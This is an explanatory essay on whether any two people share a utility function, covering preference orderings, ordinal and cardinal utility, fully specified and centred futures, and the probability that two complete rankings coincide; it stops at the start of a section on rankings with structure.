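# Do any two people have the same utility function? Preference orderings over complete futures, and what makes them differ

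## The claim, and what it means to share a utility function

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns numbers to options so that the option a person prefers always gets the higher number. In the simplest version of the theory, the numbers represent only the order of the person's preferences. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, and philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational.

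Two people share a utility function, as the term is used here, if they rank all the options in the same order. This happens all the time when there are only a few options. It is harder when the options are all the possible futures of the world, each described fully enough to include everything anyone cares about. One view holds that bias, upbringing and differing beliefs shape each person's ranking so much that no two people would put these futures in exactly the same order.

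### The exchange on LessWrong

The claim in this form comes from the comments on *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, which MacAskill (2012) posted on 15 November on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and ethics. The post asked for donations to two charities that MacAskill had helped found. Commenters then discussed how to weigh animal suffering against human suffering, and later the case of a parent who can save either her own child or a stranger's child who has a better chance of survival.

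The commenter MugaSofer thought the parent should save the stranger's child. MugaSofer argued that all humans share a utility function, and that a parent who picks her own child acts on a bias and against her own ethics. Kawoomba asked why anyone should give up their own child for one they care about less. An objection in another comment was that if every partiality is a bias, then so is a taste for yogurt-flavoured ice cream.

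MugaSofer inferred a shared utility function from how people respond to persuasion. In MugaSofer's view, convincing people that murder is good requires convincing them that it leads to things they already consider good. People change their beliefs consistently in response to argument, so MugaSofer reasoned that they must be working from the same standard, however badly they apply it. MugaSofer, a vegetarian, gave the example of meat eaters who turn against factory farming once they see its conditions. When another commenter asked for evidence beyond anecdote, MugaSofer had none, called the example terrible, and offered racism as a better case of a moral disagreement that rests on a factual mistake.

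In the same thread, an opponent of MugaSofer's replied that utility in its simplest form is just a preference ordering over some set of possible states. The commenter granted that people may well share some basic feelings, but argued that layers of bias and acculturation (adopting preferences from one's society and groups) lie between those feelings and the ordering, probably enough to make the result "effectively unique to the individual". The commenter would be very surprised to find two people with exactly the same preferences over fully specified future states, though large chunks of their preferences would probably look similar.

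Part of this quarrel was about the term "utility function". The same commenter pointed out that people on the forum tended to use it to mean fundamental moral impulses. The two sides eventually settled on "moral architecture" for what MugaSofer had in mind, though MugaSofer still held that a common morality underlies people's different conduct.

The rest of the disagreement was real, and the argument from persuasion is weaker than MugaSofer thought. Suppose two voters both drop their support for a dam when they learn that it will flood an inhabited village. This is good evidence that both rank flooding the village below having no dam, but it is no evidence about how either of them ranks the dam against a coal plant, or a flooded forest against higher electricity bills. Successful arguments can show that two people's rankings overlap on the matters argued about, but to share a utility function,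 they would have to agree on every pair of options.

### Preferences, orderings and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. Theorists usually begin with the weaker relation "at least as good as", written A ≽ B, and use it to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when she finds A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. She is indifferent, written A ~ B, when she finds each at least as good as the other.

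Two conditions turn such a relation into a ranking:

- *Completeness:* for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity:* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all the options under consideration. Indifference is compatible with completeness, because a person who is indifferent between two options has compared them and ranked them equally. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids destroyed or the giant panda extinct has not ranked those outcomes, so her preferences are incomplete. Real people may well fall short of these conditions, and LessWrong's definition of "utility function" includes a warning that utility functions fit individual humans poorly. Someone whose preferences form no ordering has no utility function to share. The claim examined here is that each person has an ordering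 and no two people have the same one.

The usual evidence about a person's preferences is what she chooses. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice made when other options were available. If Jill takes a banana from a bowl that also has apples in it, we infer that she finds a banana at least as good as an apple, but we can't tell from this choice alone whether she strictly prefers it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice, which would have removed mental states from the subject. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

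One reason to distinguish preferences from choices is that people choose based on their beliefs, which can be false. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, notes that someone can prefer x to y and still choose y when x is on offer, because she thinks the choice is between z and y. For example, a guest who prefers coffee to tea might take the tea because she mistakenly believes the coffee pot holds hot water. An observer who inferred her preferences from her choice alone would wrongly conclude that she prefers tea to coffee.

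People also have preferences among things they will never be able to choose. In the chapter's example, a man called Marty may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though neither was up to him. Complete futures are an extreme case. Nobody ever chooses between them, so we have to infer a person's ranking from smaller choices, or ask.

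### From an ordering to numbers

A function u represents an ordering if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has such a function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Jill prefers bread to a banana, is indifferent between a banana and a pineapple, and prefers either of those to an apple.

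| Option | At least as good as | Utility by counting | Another numbering that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | bread, banana, pineapple, apple | 4 | 100 |
| Banana | banana, pineapple, apple | 3 | 7 |
| Pineapple | banana, pineapple, apple | 3 | 7 |
| Apple | apple | 1 | −2 |

The recipe works for any finite list. Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. Now suppose A is not at least as good as B. Then B ≽ A by completeness, so by transitivity B's count includes everything that A's does. It also includes B itself, which A's does not, so B's count is strictly higher. The order of the counts therefore matches the order of the preferences.

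The recipe fails without transitivity. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three get the number 2, as if the person were indifferent among them. No other assignment can represent these preferences either, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. If the options can be listed as first, second, third and so on, we can give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let each option's utility be the total weight of all the options it is at least as good as. For options that vary continuously, such as bundles of goods in any amounts, Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that a continuous utility function exists if the ordering is continuous. An ordering is continuous if, for any option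 y, the set of options at least as good as y and the set of options y is at least as good as both include their own boundaries.

The standard example of a preference that violates continuity is a lexicographic one, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. In the chapter's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Take a car y and a sequence of cars with slower acceleration but slightly higher efficiency, which gets closer and closer to y's. Helen prefers every car in the sequence to y. But she prefers y to the car at the limit, which is exactly as efficient as y and has slower acceleration, so her preference isn't continuous.

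Her ranking has no utility function, continuous or otherwise. Each level of efficiency would need its own interval of numbers, running from the slowest car at that level to the quickest, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But efficiency is a continuous scale, and it has too many levels to write in a list, even an infinite one. Since all the fractions can be listed, there are too few to give each level its own.

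Helen's ranking is still complete and transitive, and a second buyer could rank every car the same way, even though no utility function represents that ranking. So it is safer to ask whether two people's *orderings* are the same, and to treat a utility function, where one exists, as a convenient way of writing an ordering down.

### When two functions express the same preferences

The last two columns of Jill's table contain different numbers but represent her preferences equally well. When no chance is involved, only the order of the numbers matters. If u represents an ordering, so does any strictly increasing transformation of u, such as doubling or cubing every number. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same ordering are strictly increasing transformations of each other. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal*.

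Some early utilitarians thought of utility as a sensation with an intensity and a duration. Economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, so preferring X to Y meant getting more pleasure from X. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and he concluded that social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of order. After him, preference became the basic notion and utility was derived from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

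That change matters to the LessWrong dispute. If utility were a feeling, humans' shared capacity for feelings would give them largely the same utility function. Under the modern definition it does not, because two people can be capable of all the same feelings and still rank outcomes differently.

Preferences among gambles restore some of the lost information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities are *cardinal*, meaning that the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. We can still multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to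 Fahrenheit, without changing the preferences they represent. The forum post *Zero Utils* calls utility "scale and shift invariant" for this reason. Other increasing transformations generally change which gambles have the higher expected utility.

Suppose that Ruth and Tomas are both looking for work and rank three outcomes in the same way: a job abroad is best, a job at home is second, and no job is worst. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 for both of them, because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Each person's preferences then determine the utility of the job at home. It equals the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that job for certain and taking a gamble that gives the job abroad with probability p and no job otherwise, because the gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

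For Ruth, who hates the thought of unemployment, p is 0.8, and for Tomas, who is bored at home, it is 0.3. Suppose each can choose between the post at home and a gamble with an even chance of the post abroad or no post. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for both, so Ruth turns it down and Tomas accepts it. No positive linear transformation turns Ruth's utilities into Tomas's, because it would have to keep 0 and 1 fixed, and the only one that does so also keeps 0.8 fixed.

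Other transformations can change which gambles Ruth would accept. Squaring all her numbers keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the post at home from 0.8 to 0.64. With the original numbers, Ruth prefers the post at home to a 70 per cent chance of the post abroad, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. With the squared numbers, she would take the gamble, because 0.7 is more than 0.64.

Ruth and Tomas have the same preferences over the three outcomes but not over gambles on those outcomes, so whether they share preferences depends on what they are ranking. People who agree about sure outcomes can still disagree about gambles, but people who disagree about sure outcomes must also disagree about some gambles, because a sure outcome is itself a gamble with a probability of 1.

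The comment on LessWrong was about future states, which leave nothing to chance. If its author was right that no two people rank those identically, then no two people rank all gambles on them identically either. But even two people who ranked all complete futures alike could still disagree about a risky medical treatment or a speculative investment, because people choosing under uncertainty can't pick a complete future outright.

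The word "unique" is used in two senses here. When economists write that a utility function is "unique up to" an increasing or a positive linear transformation, they are counting the functions that fit one ordering. The commenter who wrote that a person's preferences are effectively unique was counting the people who have that ordering. The theorem about functions can't be used to work out how many people share an ordering. If Ruth had an identical twin with identical preferences, the same infinite set of utility functions would fit them both. A hermit whose preferences nobody else has ever shared would also have infinitely many.

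The cardinal scale places each outcome between a person's own best and worst outcomes, so it doesn't compare how strongly different people want something. We can't tell from Ruth's 0.8 and Tomas's 0.3 for the post at home whether Ruth cares more about work overall than Tomas does.

### The argument in premises

The commenter's argument is only a few lines long, and it is easier to follow with its steps separated. The terms "bias" and "acculturation" are the commenter's. MugaSofer added mistaken beliefs as another reason why people who share a morality act differently, and the fullest version of the argument includes them.

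1. A utility function is a numerical stand-in for a preference ordering over states of the world.
2. The feelings that people have in common do not fix that ordering.
3. Bias, acculturation and beliefs come between the feelings and the ordering and help to shape it.
4. Biases, acculturation and beliefs differ from person to person.
5. So the orderings differ, and no two people rank fully specified futures identically.

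Premise 1 is the standard definition. Rejecting it requires using the words to mean something else, as MugaSofer did, and then the two sides are discussing different claims.

For premise 2, the commenter gave the example that most people feel pain when hit on the head and embarrassment when humiliated. The commenter conjectured that the basic moral impulses might nevertheless add up like the terms of a polynomial, with coefficients that vary between people or populations. Two people with the same feelings could then have opposite preferences. Suppose both dislike pain and embarrassment, and each prefers the outcome with the lower weighted total. Outcome X brings 3 units of pain and 1 of embarrassment, and outcome Y brings 1 unit of pain and 2 of embarrassment. Someone who gives both feelings a weight of 1 gets totals of 4 for X and 3 for Y, and prefers Y. Someone who weights embarrassment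 three times as heavily as pain gets 6 for X and 7 for Y, and prefers X.

In this model, any two people whose relative weights differ even slightly will order some pair of outcomes differently, provided outcomes come in fine enough grades. A person who weights embarrassment one and a half times as heavily as pain agrees with the first person about X and Y, with totals of 4.5 and 4. But they disagree when choosing between 5 units of pain and 4 of embarrassment. The first person picks the embarrassment, which totals 4 rather than 5, and the other picks the pain, which totals 5 rather than 6. This toy model, with two feelings and linear weighting, proves that people with the same feelings can order outcomes differently, but it doesn't establish whether actual people's weights differ.

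In the triage case, both sides of the thread could accept that parents generally save their own children. MugaSofer called this a bias that leads parents away from a utility function they all share. Kawoomba treated it as part of what parents want, which means the mothers of two different children disagree about whether a future in which the first child lives is better than one in which the second does. The observed behaviour is the same under either view. Watching parents therefore can't settle whether their utility functions differ until we decide which influences on choice count as part of a person's preferences, and premise 3 assumes that biases do.

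Premise 4 is the least controversial. Nobody in the thread denied that people grow up in different places and believe different things.

However, the conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because different influences can produce the same preferences. A woman from Lagos and a man from Oslo, whose upbringings had almost nothing in common, may both rank bread above bananas and bananas above apples. The argument also needs the premise that the different influences change at least one comparison in the ranking and that other influences do not cancel the change. This is doubtful for a ranking of a few foods, but much more plausible for a ranking of complete futures, which differ in countless respects that two people could disagree about. The commenter seems to have recognized that this is a matter of likelihood, and expressed surprise at the idea of a match without calling it impossible.

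### Strictly unique and effectively unique

The comment pairs "exactly the same preferences" with "effectively unique", but the two phrases describe different degrees of difference. An ordering can be unique in one sense but not the other.

An ordering is *strictly unique* if no other living person shares it exactly. Two orderings differ if even one pair of futures is reversed, however trivial the difference between those futures. Suppose two sisters agree about everything except two futures that are identical but for the colour of one front door in Lisbon. One sister slightly prefers the green door and the other the blue. If each sister's ordering also differs from everybody else's in at least one pair, both orderings are strictly unique, though for most purposes we would say the sisters want the same things. Strict uniqueness is therefore consistent with the commenter's remark that large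 chunks would look similar.

An ordering is *effectively unique* if it differs from everyone else's by enough to show in choices, and by more than the person's own ranking varies over time. The second condition is needed because people's rankings change. A commenter in the same thread observed that people evaluate the same things differently depending on the order in which they come up and how recently they have eaten. Suppose a man ranks a hundred pairs of options in January and again in March, and reverses ten of them. If his neighbour's January answers differ from his on eight pairs, his January answers are closer to his neighbour's than to his own in March. It would then be odd to call his ranking his own in any sense that matters, even though all three sets of answers differ.

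Effective uniqueness implies strict uniqueness, but not the reverse. The two also require different evidence. If two people rank even one pair of futures in opposite order, their orderings differ, but no finite questionnaire can prove that their orderings are the same, because they might disagree on the next question. Surveys that find wide agreement therefore cannot refute strict uniqueness, and the case for it has to rest largely on how many comparisons there are and how easily people could differ on one of them. Establishing effective uniqueness also requires measuring how much people's rankings differ from one another and how much each person's ranking changes when they answer the same questions again.

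## What a fully specified future is, and whose place in it one takes

Nobody has written out a list of complete futures, so before asking whether two people would rank them alike, we need to know what such a future contains, how finely to distinguish one from another, and whether to describe it from anyone's point of view.

### States, acts and outcomes

Decision theorists usually describe a choice under uncertainty using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) defines a *state* as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An *outcome*, which Savage called a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state.

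In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If she breaks the sixth into the bowl, she gets a six-egg omelet if it is good and loses the other five if it is rotten. If she breaks it into a saucer first, she gets a six-egg or a five-egg omelet but has to wash the saucer either way. If she throws it away, she gets a five-egg omelet and wastes the sixth egg if it was good. The act and the state together determine the outcome.

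When this description seems to omit something, Savage enlarges it. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, there are four states instead of two. If the cook must also consider what else to eat if the omelet is ruined, "break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as breaking the egg and having toast if it turns out to be bad. At the limit, a state covers the whole history of the universe, and an act is a plan for the rest of one's life. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand that anyone decide this way, and added that people cannot even plan a picnic like that.

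People decide within *small worlds* instead, which ignore most of the distinctions in the *grand world*. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, can be in 2¹² = 4,096 states. A cook who cares only about the one brown egg needs two states, each covering 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world.

The outcomes in a small world also leave uncertainty unresolved. Savage's Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The small world treats each of these as a sure outcome, but how good the convertible turns out to be depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family leaves him short of cash. Buying it is therefore an act in the grand world, with different results in different states. A ranking of cars mixes preferences with expectations, while a ranking of fully specified futures does not, because nothing in those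 futures is uncertain. Two buyers who ranked all complete futures identically might still buy different cars if only one of them expected the holiday.

Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that modern followers of Savage treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Savage himself used the grand world mainly to analyse small worlds, and suspected that a truly sure outcome was an idealization that nothing in life comes close to. The claim that no two people share a utility function concerns how people rank these idealized outcomes.

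### How much a description must include

The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent". *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who may prefer coffee at seven in the morning with his cereal, and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. An observer who wrote down only "coffee" and "beer" would think he had changed his mind during the day, although his preferences between the fully described options had stayed the same. Incomplete descriptions can also make two people look different, since if we asked one man at breakfast and another after he had mown the lawn, we might conclude that they had opposite tastes.

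Arrow's requirement concerns one agent at a time, but to compare two people, we need descriptions that include whatever either of them cares about. The extra detail doesn't distort the preferences of the person who cares about less. If Ines doesn't care about the colour of doors, we can split each of her futures into a green-door version and a blue-door version, and she will be indifferent between the two.

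It is harder to decide whose way of dividing up the possibilities to use. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from choices as a person would describe them and derive the states and outcomes from her preferences among them. The lists of states and outcomes are then as subjective as her probabilities and utilities, and she may treat two descriptions of one event as two different events. If two people divide up the possibilities differently, somebody else has to supply a common list before we can ask whether they rank its items the same way.

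Descriptions can also be too fine. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in 1991 with the case of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. So he has four options, which he ranks in this order:

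home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive. But we could make anyone's preferences transitive in the same way, by counting an option as a different one whenever the alternative to it changes, and transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choices. Broome suggested two remedies. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction between outcomes, but require people to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference. Both remedies need a theory of which preferences are rational, and followers of Hume, who reject only inconsistent preferences, don't accept that there is one.

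The philosopher James Dreier tried to help the Humeans by asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he can imagine it, and his answer would show whether he really cares what he has turned down. Mamou objects that some people whose preferences make sense would fail this test. A woman might have the same circle of preferences because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would still prefer the mountains to staying at home, whatever she had turned down. Mamou thinks standard decision theory takes the descriptions of the options for granted, and a separate theory has to establish which descriptions are legitimate.

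Under the definition used here, a difference between futures counts if anyone cares about it, so a complete future includes what people turned down. Transitivity still applies to Maurice's ranking of the four options. He prefers staying home after turning down Rome to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer staying home after turning down Rome to mountaineering. But no observer can see him violate this requirement, because he never faces a choice between those two options.

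A stricter definition would make people's orderings more alike. The two sisters disagree only about the colour of a front door in Lisbon. If rationality required indifference to door colours, at least one of them would be making a mistake, and their orderings would match once it was corrected. Whether two orderings are exactly the same therefore depends partly on which differences we allow people to have preferences about.

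### Worlds and experiences

De Blanc (2009) argued in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a LessWrong post, that we can rank futures by more than what we will experience in them. Some people disagree because the outside world affects our decisions only through our minds. On their view, a woman who says she would die to save others must expect so much satisfaction in her last moments that it outweighs the rest of her life. De Blanc's objection is that this confuses the mind that does the ranking with the future mind that it imagines. The woman compares possible futures in her head, and her own later experience is only one part of each, so she can rank them by her pleasure or by how many people have ice cream cones.

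A commenter on the post proposed a test in which your best friend is dying and you can choose between two pills. One cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he is dead. The other lets him die but convinces you that he has recovered and moved to another planet, and gives you pleasant hallucinated conversations with him. The commenter presumed that you would cure him. Anyone who would prefers a future in which her own experience is worse.

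Another commenter objected that an agent has access only to sense data, so any utility function it can calculate must take sense data as its input. Sense data may be our only evidence for predicting what each pill would do. But the person who cures her friend knows that her later sense data will be worse, and she chooses that future anyway. If people can care about facts they will never discover, a fully specified future has to include those facts.

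### Preferences that nobody has formed

Nobody can hold even one complete future in mind, let alone compare every pair. Blume and colleagues think it absurd to assume that people facing complex problems could state a complete ranking of the alternatives, and their theory allows for incomplete preferences. If a preference had to be a conscious judgement, nobody would have an ordering of complete futures, so no two people could have the same one.

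Preferences can also be dispositions. A man who has never wondered whether he would rather lose his sense of smell or the hearing in one ear may still be disposed to give a definite answer. General attitudes settle many comparisons at once. Someone who always prefers less toothache, other things being equal, ranks every pair of futures that differ only in how much toothache she suffers, without having thought about any of them.

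The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies gaps in people's preferences by how they could be resolved. If a gap can be filled in only one way, it is natural to think that the person already had the preference and only needed to discover it. If she could fill it in several ways, perhaps depending on which consideration comes to mind first, she has no preference until she forms one. Two people with the same dispositions could then form different preferences by chance. Other gaps cannot be filled, because the person has no way to weigh the alternatives.

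These gaps make it doubtful that anyone has a complete ordering of futures, but people can still differ. If two people have settled, conflicting preferences about the same pair of futures, their orderings will differ however the gaps are filled.

### One cake, two people

Suppose Amal and Bea have identical tastes and there is one slice of cake. In one future Amal eats it, in the other Bea does, and everything else is the same. Each wants the cake for herself, so they rank the two futures in opposite orders. Neither is biased, and their disagreement doesn't depend on differences in culture or belief. They would still disagree about which future was better if each generously wanted the other to have the cake.

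With more goods to divide, people with identical tastes can even have completely reversed rankings. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow gives an example in which two people divide ten units of each of two goods, and each cares only about her own share. Suppose the two people, Amal and Bea, both value a unit of the second good twice as much as a unit of the first.

| Division | Amal's units of each good | Bea's units of each good | Value to Amal | Value to Bea |
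|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 and 1 | 5 and 9 | 7 | 23 |
| Y | 4 and 2 | 6 and 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Z | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 | 9 | 21 |

Amal ranks Z first and X last, and Bea does the opposite. The two values always add up to 30, so anything better for one is worse for the other.

Anyone who puts herself first will therefore rank some futures differently from almost everyone else. Others who put themselves first will disagree with her about who should get the cake, and impartial people will be indifferent. Only people devoted enough to put her interests ahead of their own could share her ordering. People who put their own families first will disagree with members of other families in the same way, as the two mothers did in the triage case.

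Since most people are partial to some degree, this almost guarantees that their orderings are strictly unique. That would make the LessWrong commenter right, but not for the reason the commenter gave, which was that people's biases and upbringing shape what they want. Amal and Bea want the same thing, and their orderings differ only because they are different people.

### Centred futures

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explained how a desire can concern who one is as well as what the world is like. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of them he is. Both want to live in exactly this world, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, his new desire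 would be about which god he is rather than what the world is like, since the world already has a god on the tallest mountain.

Lewis found a similar idea in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who discussed a cat that is fleeing a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws. The cat wants to be the one on the roof in such a world, not the one in the dog's jaws. Quine considered marking the cat's position by pairing each world with a designated point in it, and Lewis suggested designating an inhabitant instead. Similarly, a *centred future* is a fully specified future together with a marker for which person in it one is. Lewis argued that decision theory needs very little change to allow for this, because we can assign utilities to centred worlds just as we did to worlds.

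We can now compare Amal and Bea from their own places. For any future w, let w* be the same future with their places exchanged. They rank futures alike from their own places if, for all futures w and v:

Amal finds w at least as good as v exactly when Bea finds w* at least as good as v*.

If w is the future in which Amal eats the cake, w* is the one in which Bea eats it. Amal prefers w to w*, and Bea prefers w* to w, so the condition holds for this pair. The claim that no two people share a utility function then means that no two people meet this condition for all futures. Amal and Bea swap only their circumstances and keep their own tastes. Whether Amal would rather be Bea with Bea's tastes is a matter of extended preferences, which raise further problems.

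Two pure egoists with the same tastes meet the condition even though they would compete for cake. If one prefers cake and the other cheese, they fail it, because they would want different things in the same place.

Parents are a mixed case. Two mothers may both put their own child ahead of other children, and if they exchange places, their children do too. They may still differ in how much more their own child counts. Suppose one mother considers a year of illness for her own child as bad as five such years for other children. She would rather her child were ill for a year than that ten others were. A mother who counts her own child's illness twenty times as heavily has the opposite preference, and the two still disagree when each describes the futures from her own place.

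A strict impartialist is indifferent between any future and the same future with two people's places exchanged. If Amal and Bea are both strict impartialists, it makes no difference whether we use centred futures. Bea is indifferent between w and w*, and between v and v*, so she ranks w* against v* exactly as she ranks w against v. She therefore agrees with Amal from her own place only if the two of them agree about the original futures. They may not, since one may want the greatest total happiness and the other the best possible life for whoever is worst off.

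Lewis's marker has to be placed on someone who exists in the future being ranked, but people also have preferences about futures in which they never exist. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, would much rather his parents had lived happily without ever having children than that kidnappers had killed them six months before his conception. Many people would also prefer the Axis to lose the Second World War even if this meant that they themselves never existed. Such preferences are a problem if we rank only centred futures, but we can still compare two people by exchanging their places. If Amal is missing from w, then Bea is missing from w*, and we can ask whether Amal ranks the futures without Amal in the same way as Bea ranks the corresponding futures without Bea.

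### Tastes and values

The three cases differ in how much people care about things beyond their own lives. Arrow described an individual's *tastes* as her ranking of social states according to her own consumption, and her *values* as her ranking once she adds general standards, such as equity. A pure egoist's values are the same as her tastes, while an impartialist's values may conflict with her own tastes.

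Arrow admitted that the distinction between tastes and values isn't sharp. People enjoy a neighbour's well-tended lawn much as they enjoy their own. Formally, there is no difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own grounds and his dislike of what people believe on another continent. Arrow pointed out that treating only the smoke as his business is itself a value judgement. A ranking of complete futures has to include all of these preferences, so it is a ranking by values. Markets reflect only tastes, so even perfect information about what people buy would leave out part of their orderings.

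People with the same tastes can have different values. Amal and Bea might agree about every cake they could eat and still disagree about who should get one at a party that neither of them attends. Amal might want the baker to have it, while Bea might want the hungriest person to have it. Swapping Amal's and Bea's places would change nothing at the party, so they would still disagree.

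## How likely two complete rankings are to coincide

People who compete for the same cake rank futures differently even if they have the same tastes, but comparing centred futures removes that source of disagreement. Whether two people's rankings then match depends on how many rankings are possible and how people are spread among them.

### Counting the rankings

Someone who ranks n options without ties can put any of the n first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on, so there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, or n! ("n factorial"). Three options have 6 rankings, ten have 3,628,800 and thirteen have 6,227,020,800. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so if everyone ranks the same thirteen options without ties, at least two people must rank them in the same order. Fourteen options have about 87 billion rankings, enough for everyone to have a different one.

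If we allow ties, three options have 13 possible rankings: the 6 strict ones, 6 in which two options tie, and 1 in which all three tie. Twelve options have 28 billion such rankings.

Even if there are enough possible rankings for everyone to have a different one, it isn't necessarily likely that everyone does. Suppose each person's ranking is random, with every strict ranking of the n futures equally likely. Any two people then match with probability 1/n!. One person has about 8.3 billion chances of a match, but the world contains 8.3 billion × 8.3 billion ÷ 2, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹, pairs of people.

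| Options | Possible rankings | Expected number of people who match a given person | Expected number of matching pairs in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 1.3 | 5.5 billion |
| 14 | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1 | 400 million |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000000003 | 14 |
| 21 | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0000000002 | 0.67 |

With fourteen options, most people would have a ranking that no one else shared, but there would still be hundreds of millions of pairs of people with the same ranking. The expected number of such pairs falls below one at 21 options. The chance of at least one match is still about even at that point, but with 25 options it is about two in a million.

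There are far more than 25 complete futures, so if people ranked them at random, no two rankings would match. But preferences aren't random. Almost everyone would rank a future with a cure for malaria above the same future without one, and such agreement makes matches more likely.

### Many small chances to disagree

Now suppose two very similar people agree on any given comparison with probability 0.999, independently of whether they agree on the others. The probability that they agree on all of 10,000 comparisons is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 100,000. On average, they disagree on ten.

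That chance is small for one pair of people, but the world's population is so large that someone who resembled everyone else this closely would still share all 10,000 answers with about 375,000 people on average. The expected number falls below one only after about 23,000 comparisons.

One reason the assumption of independence is unrealistic is that preferences are transitive. If two people both prefer A to B and B to C, they must also both prefer A to C. Ranking 142 options involves about 10,000 comparisons, but if the second person agrees with the first about each of the 141 pairs of neighbours in the first person's ranking, the two rankings are identical. If the probability of agreement were 0.999 for each of those pairs, independently of the others, the chance of a complete match would be 87 per cent. This is probably too high, because neighbours in a ranking are the options closest in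 value, and people are more likely to disagree about them.

The other reason is that one attitude can settle many comparisons at once. If two people differ in how much they care about animals, they will disagree about many comparisons between futures in which animals fare differently. In an extreme case, 999 out of every 1,000 pairs of people agree about everything, and the remaining pair disagrees about everything. The probability that a randomly chosen pair agrees on any one comparison is still 0.999, and the probability that they agree on all 10,000 is also 0.999. To work out how often whole rankings coincide, we therefore need to know how disagreements cluster as well as how often people agree on single comparisons.

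### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

Two different rankings may be nearly the same or completely reversed. The *Kendall distance* between them is the share of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. If one person ranks four drinks as tea, coffee, milk, water, and another ranks them as coffee, tea, water, milk, there are 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 pairs to compare. The two people disagree on the order of two pairs, tea and coffee, and milk and water, so the distance is 2/6, or about 0.33. The distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings.

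*How different are we?* (Surana, 2025) estimates these distances from household spending and interprets the measure as the probability that two people order a randomly chosen pair in opposite ways. The number of reversed pairs, before dividing by the total number of pairs, is the Kemeny distance. According to Surana, it is the only measure that meets a short list of conditions. For example, the distance must stay the same if we rename the options, or if we delete the top and bottom of the list when two people agree about those parts.

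Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, extend the definition to ties by counting half a reversal when one person is indifferent between two options and the other is not. They also prove that when there are many options, almost every random ranking disagrees with a given ranking on about half the pairs. We should therefore expect a distance of about 0.5 between people whose preferences are unrelated.

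Kendall distance gives every pair the same weight, so a disagreement about the colour of a front door counts as much as one about a war. Surana notes that weighted versions exist for cases where some disagreements matter more.

### Rankings with structure

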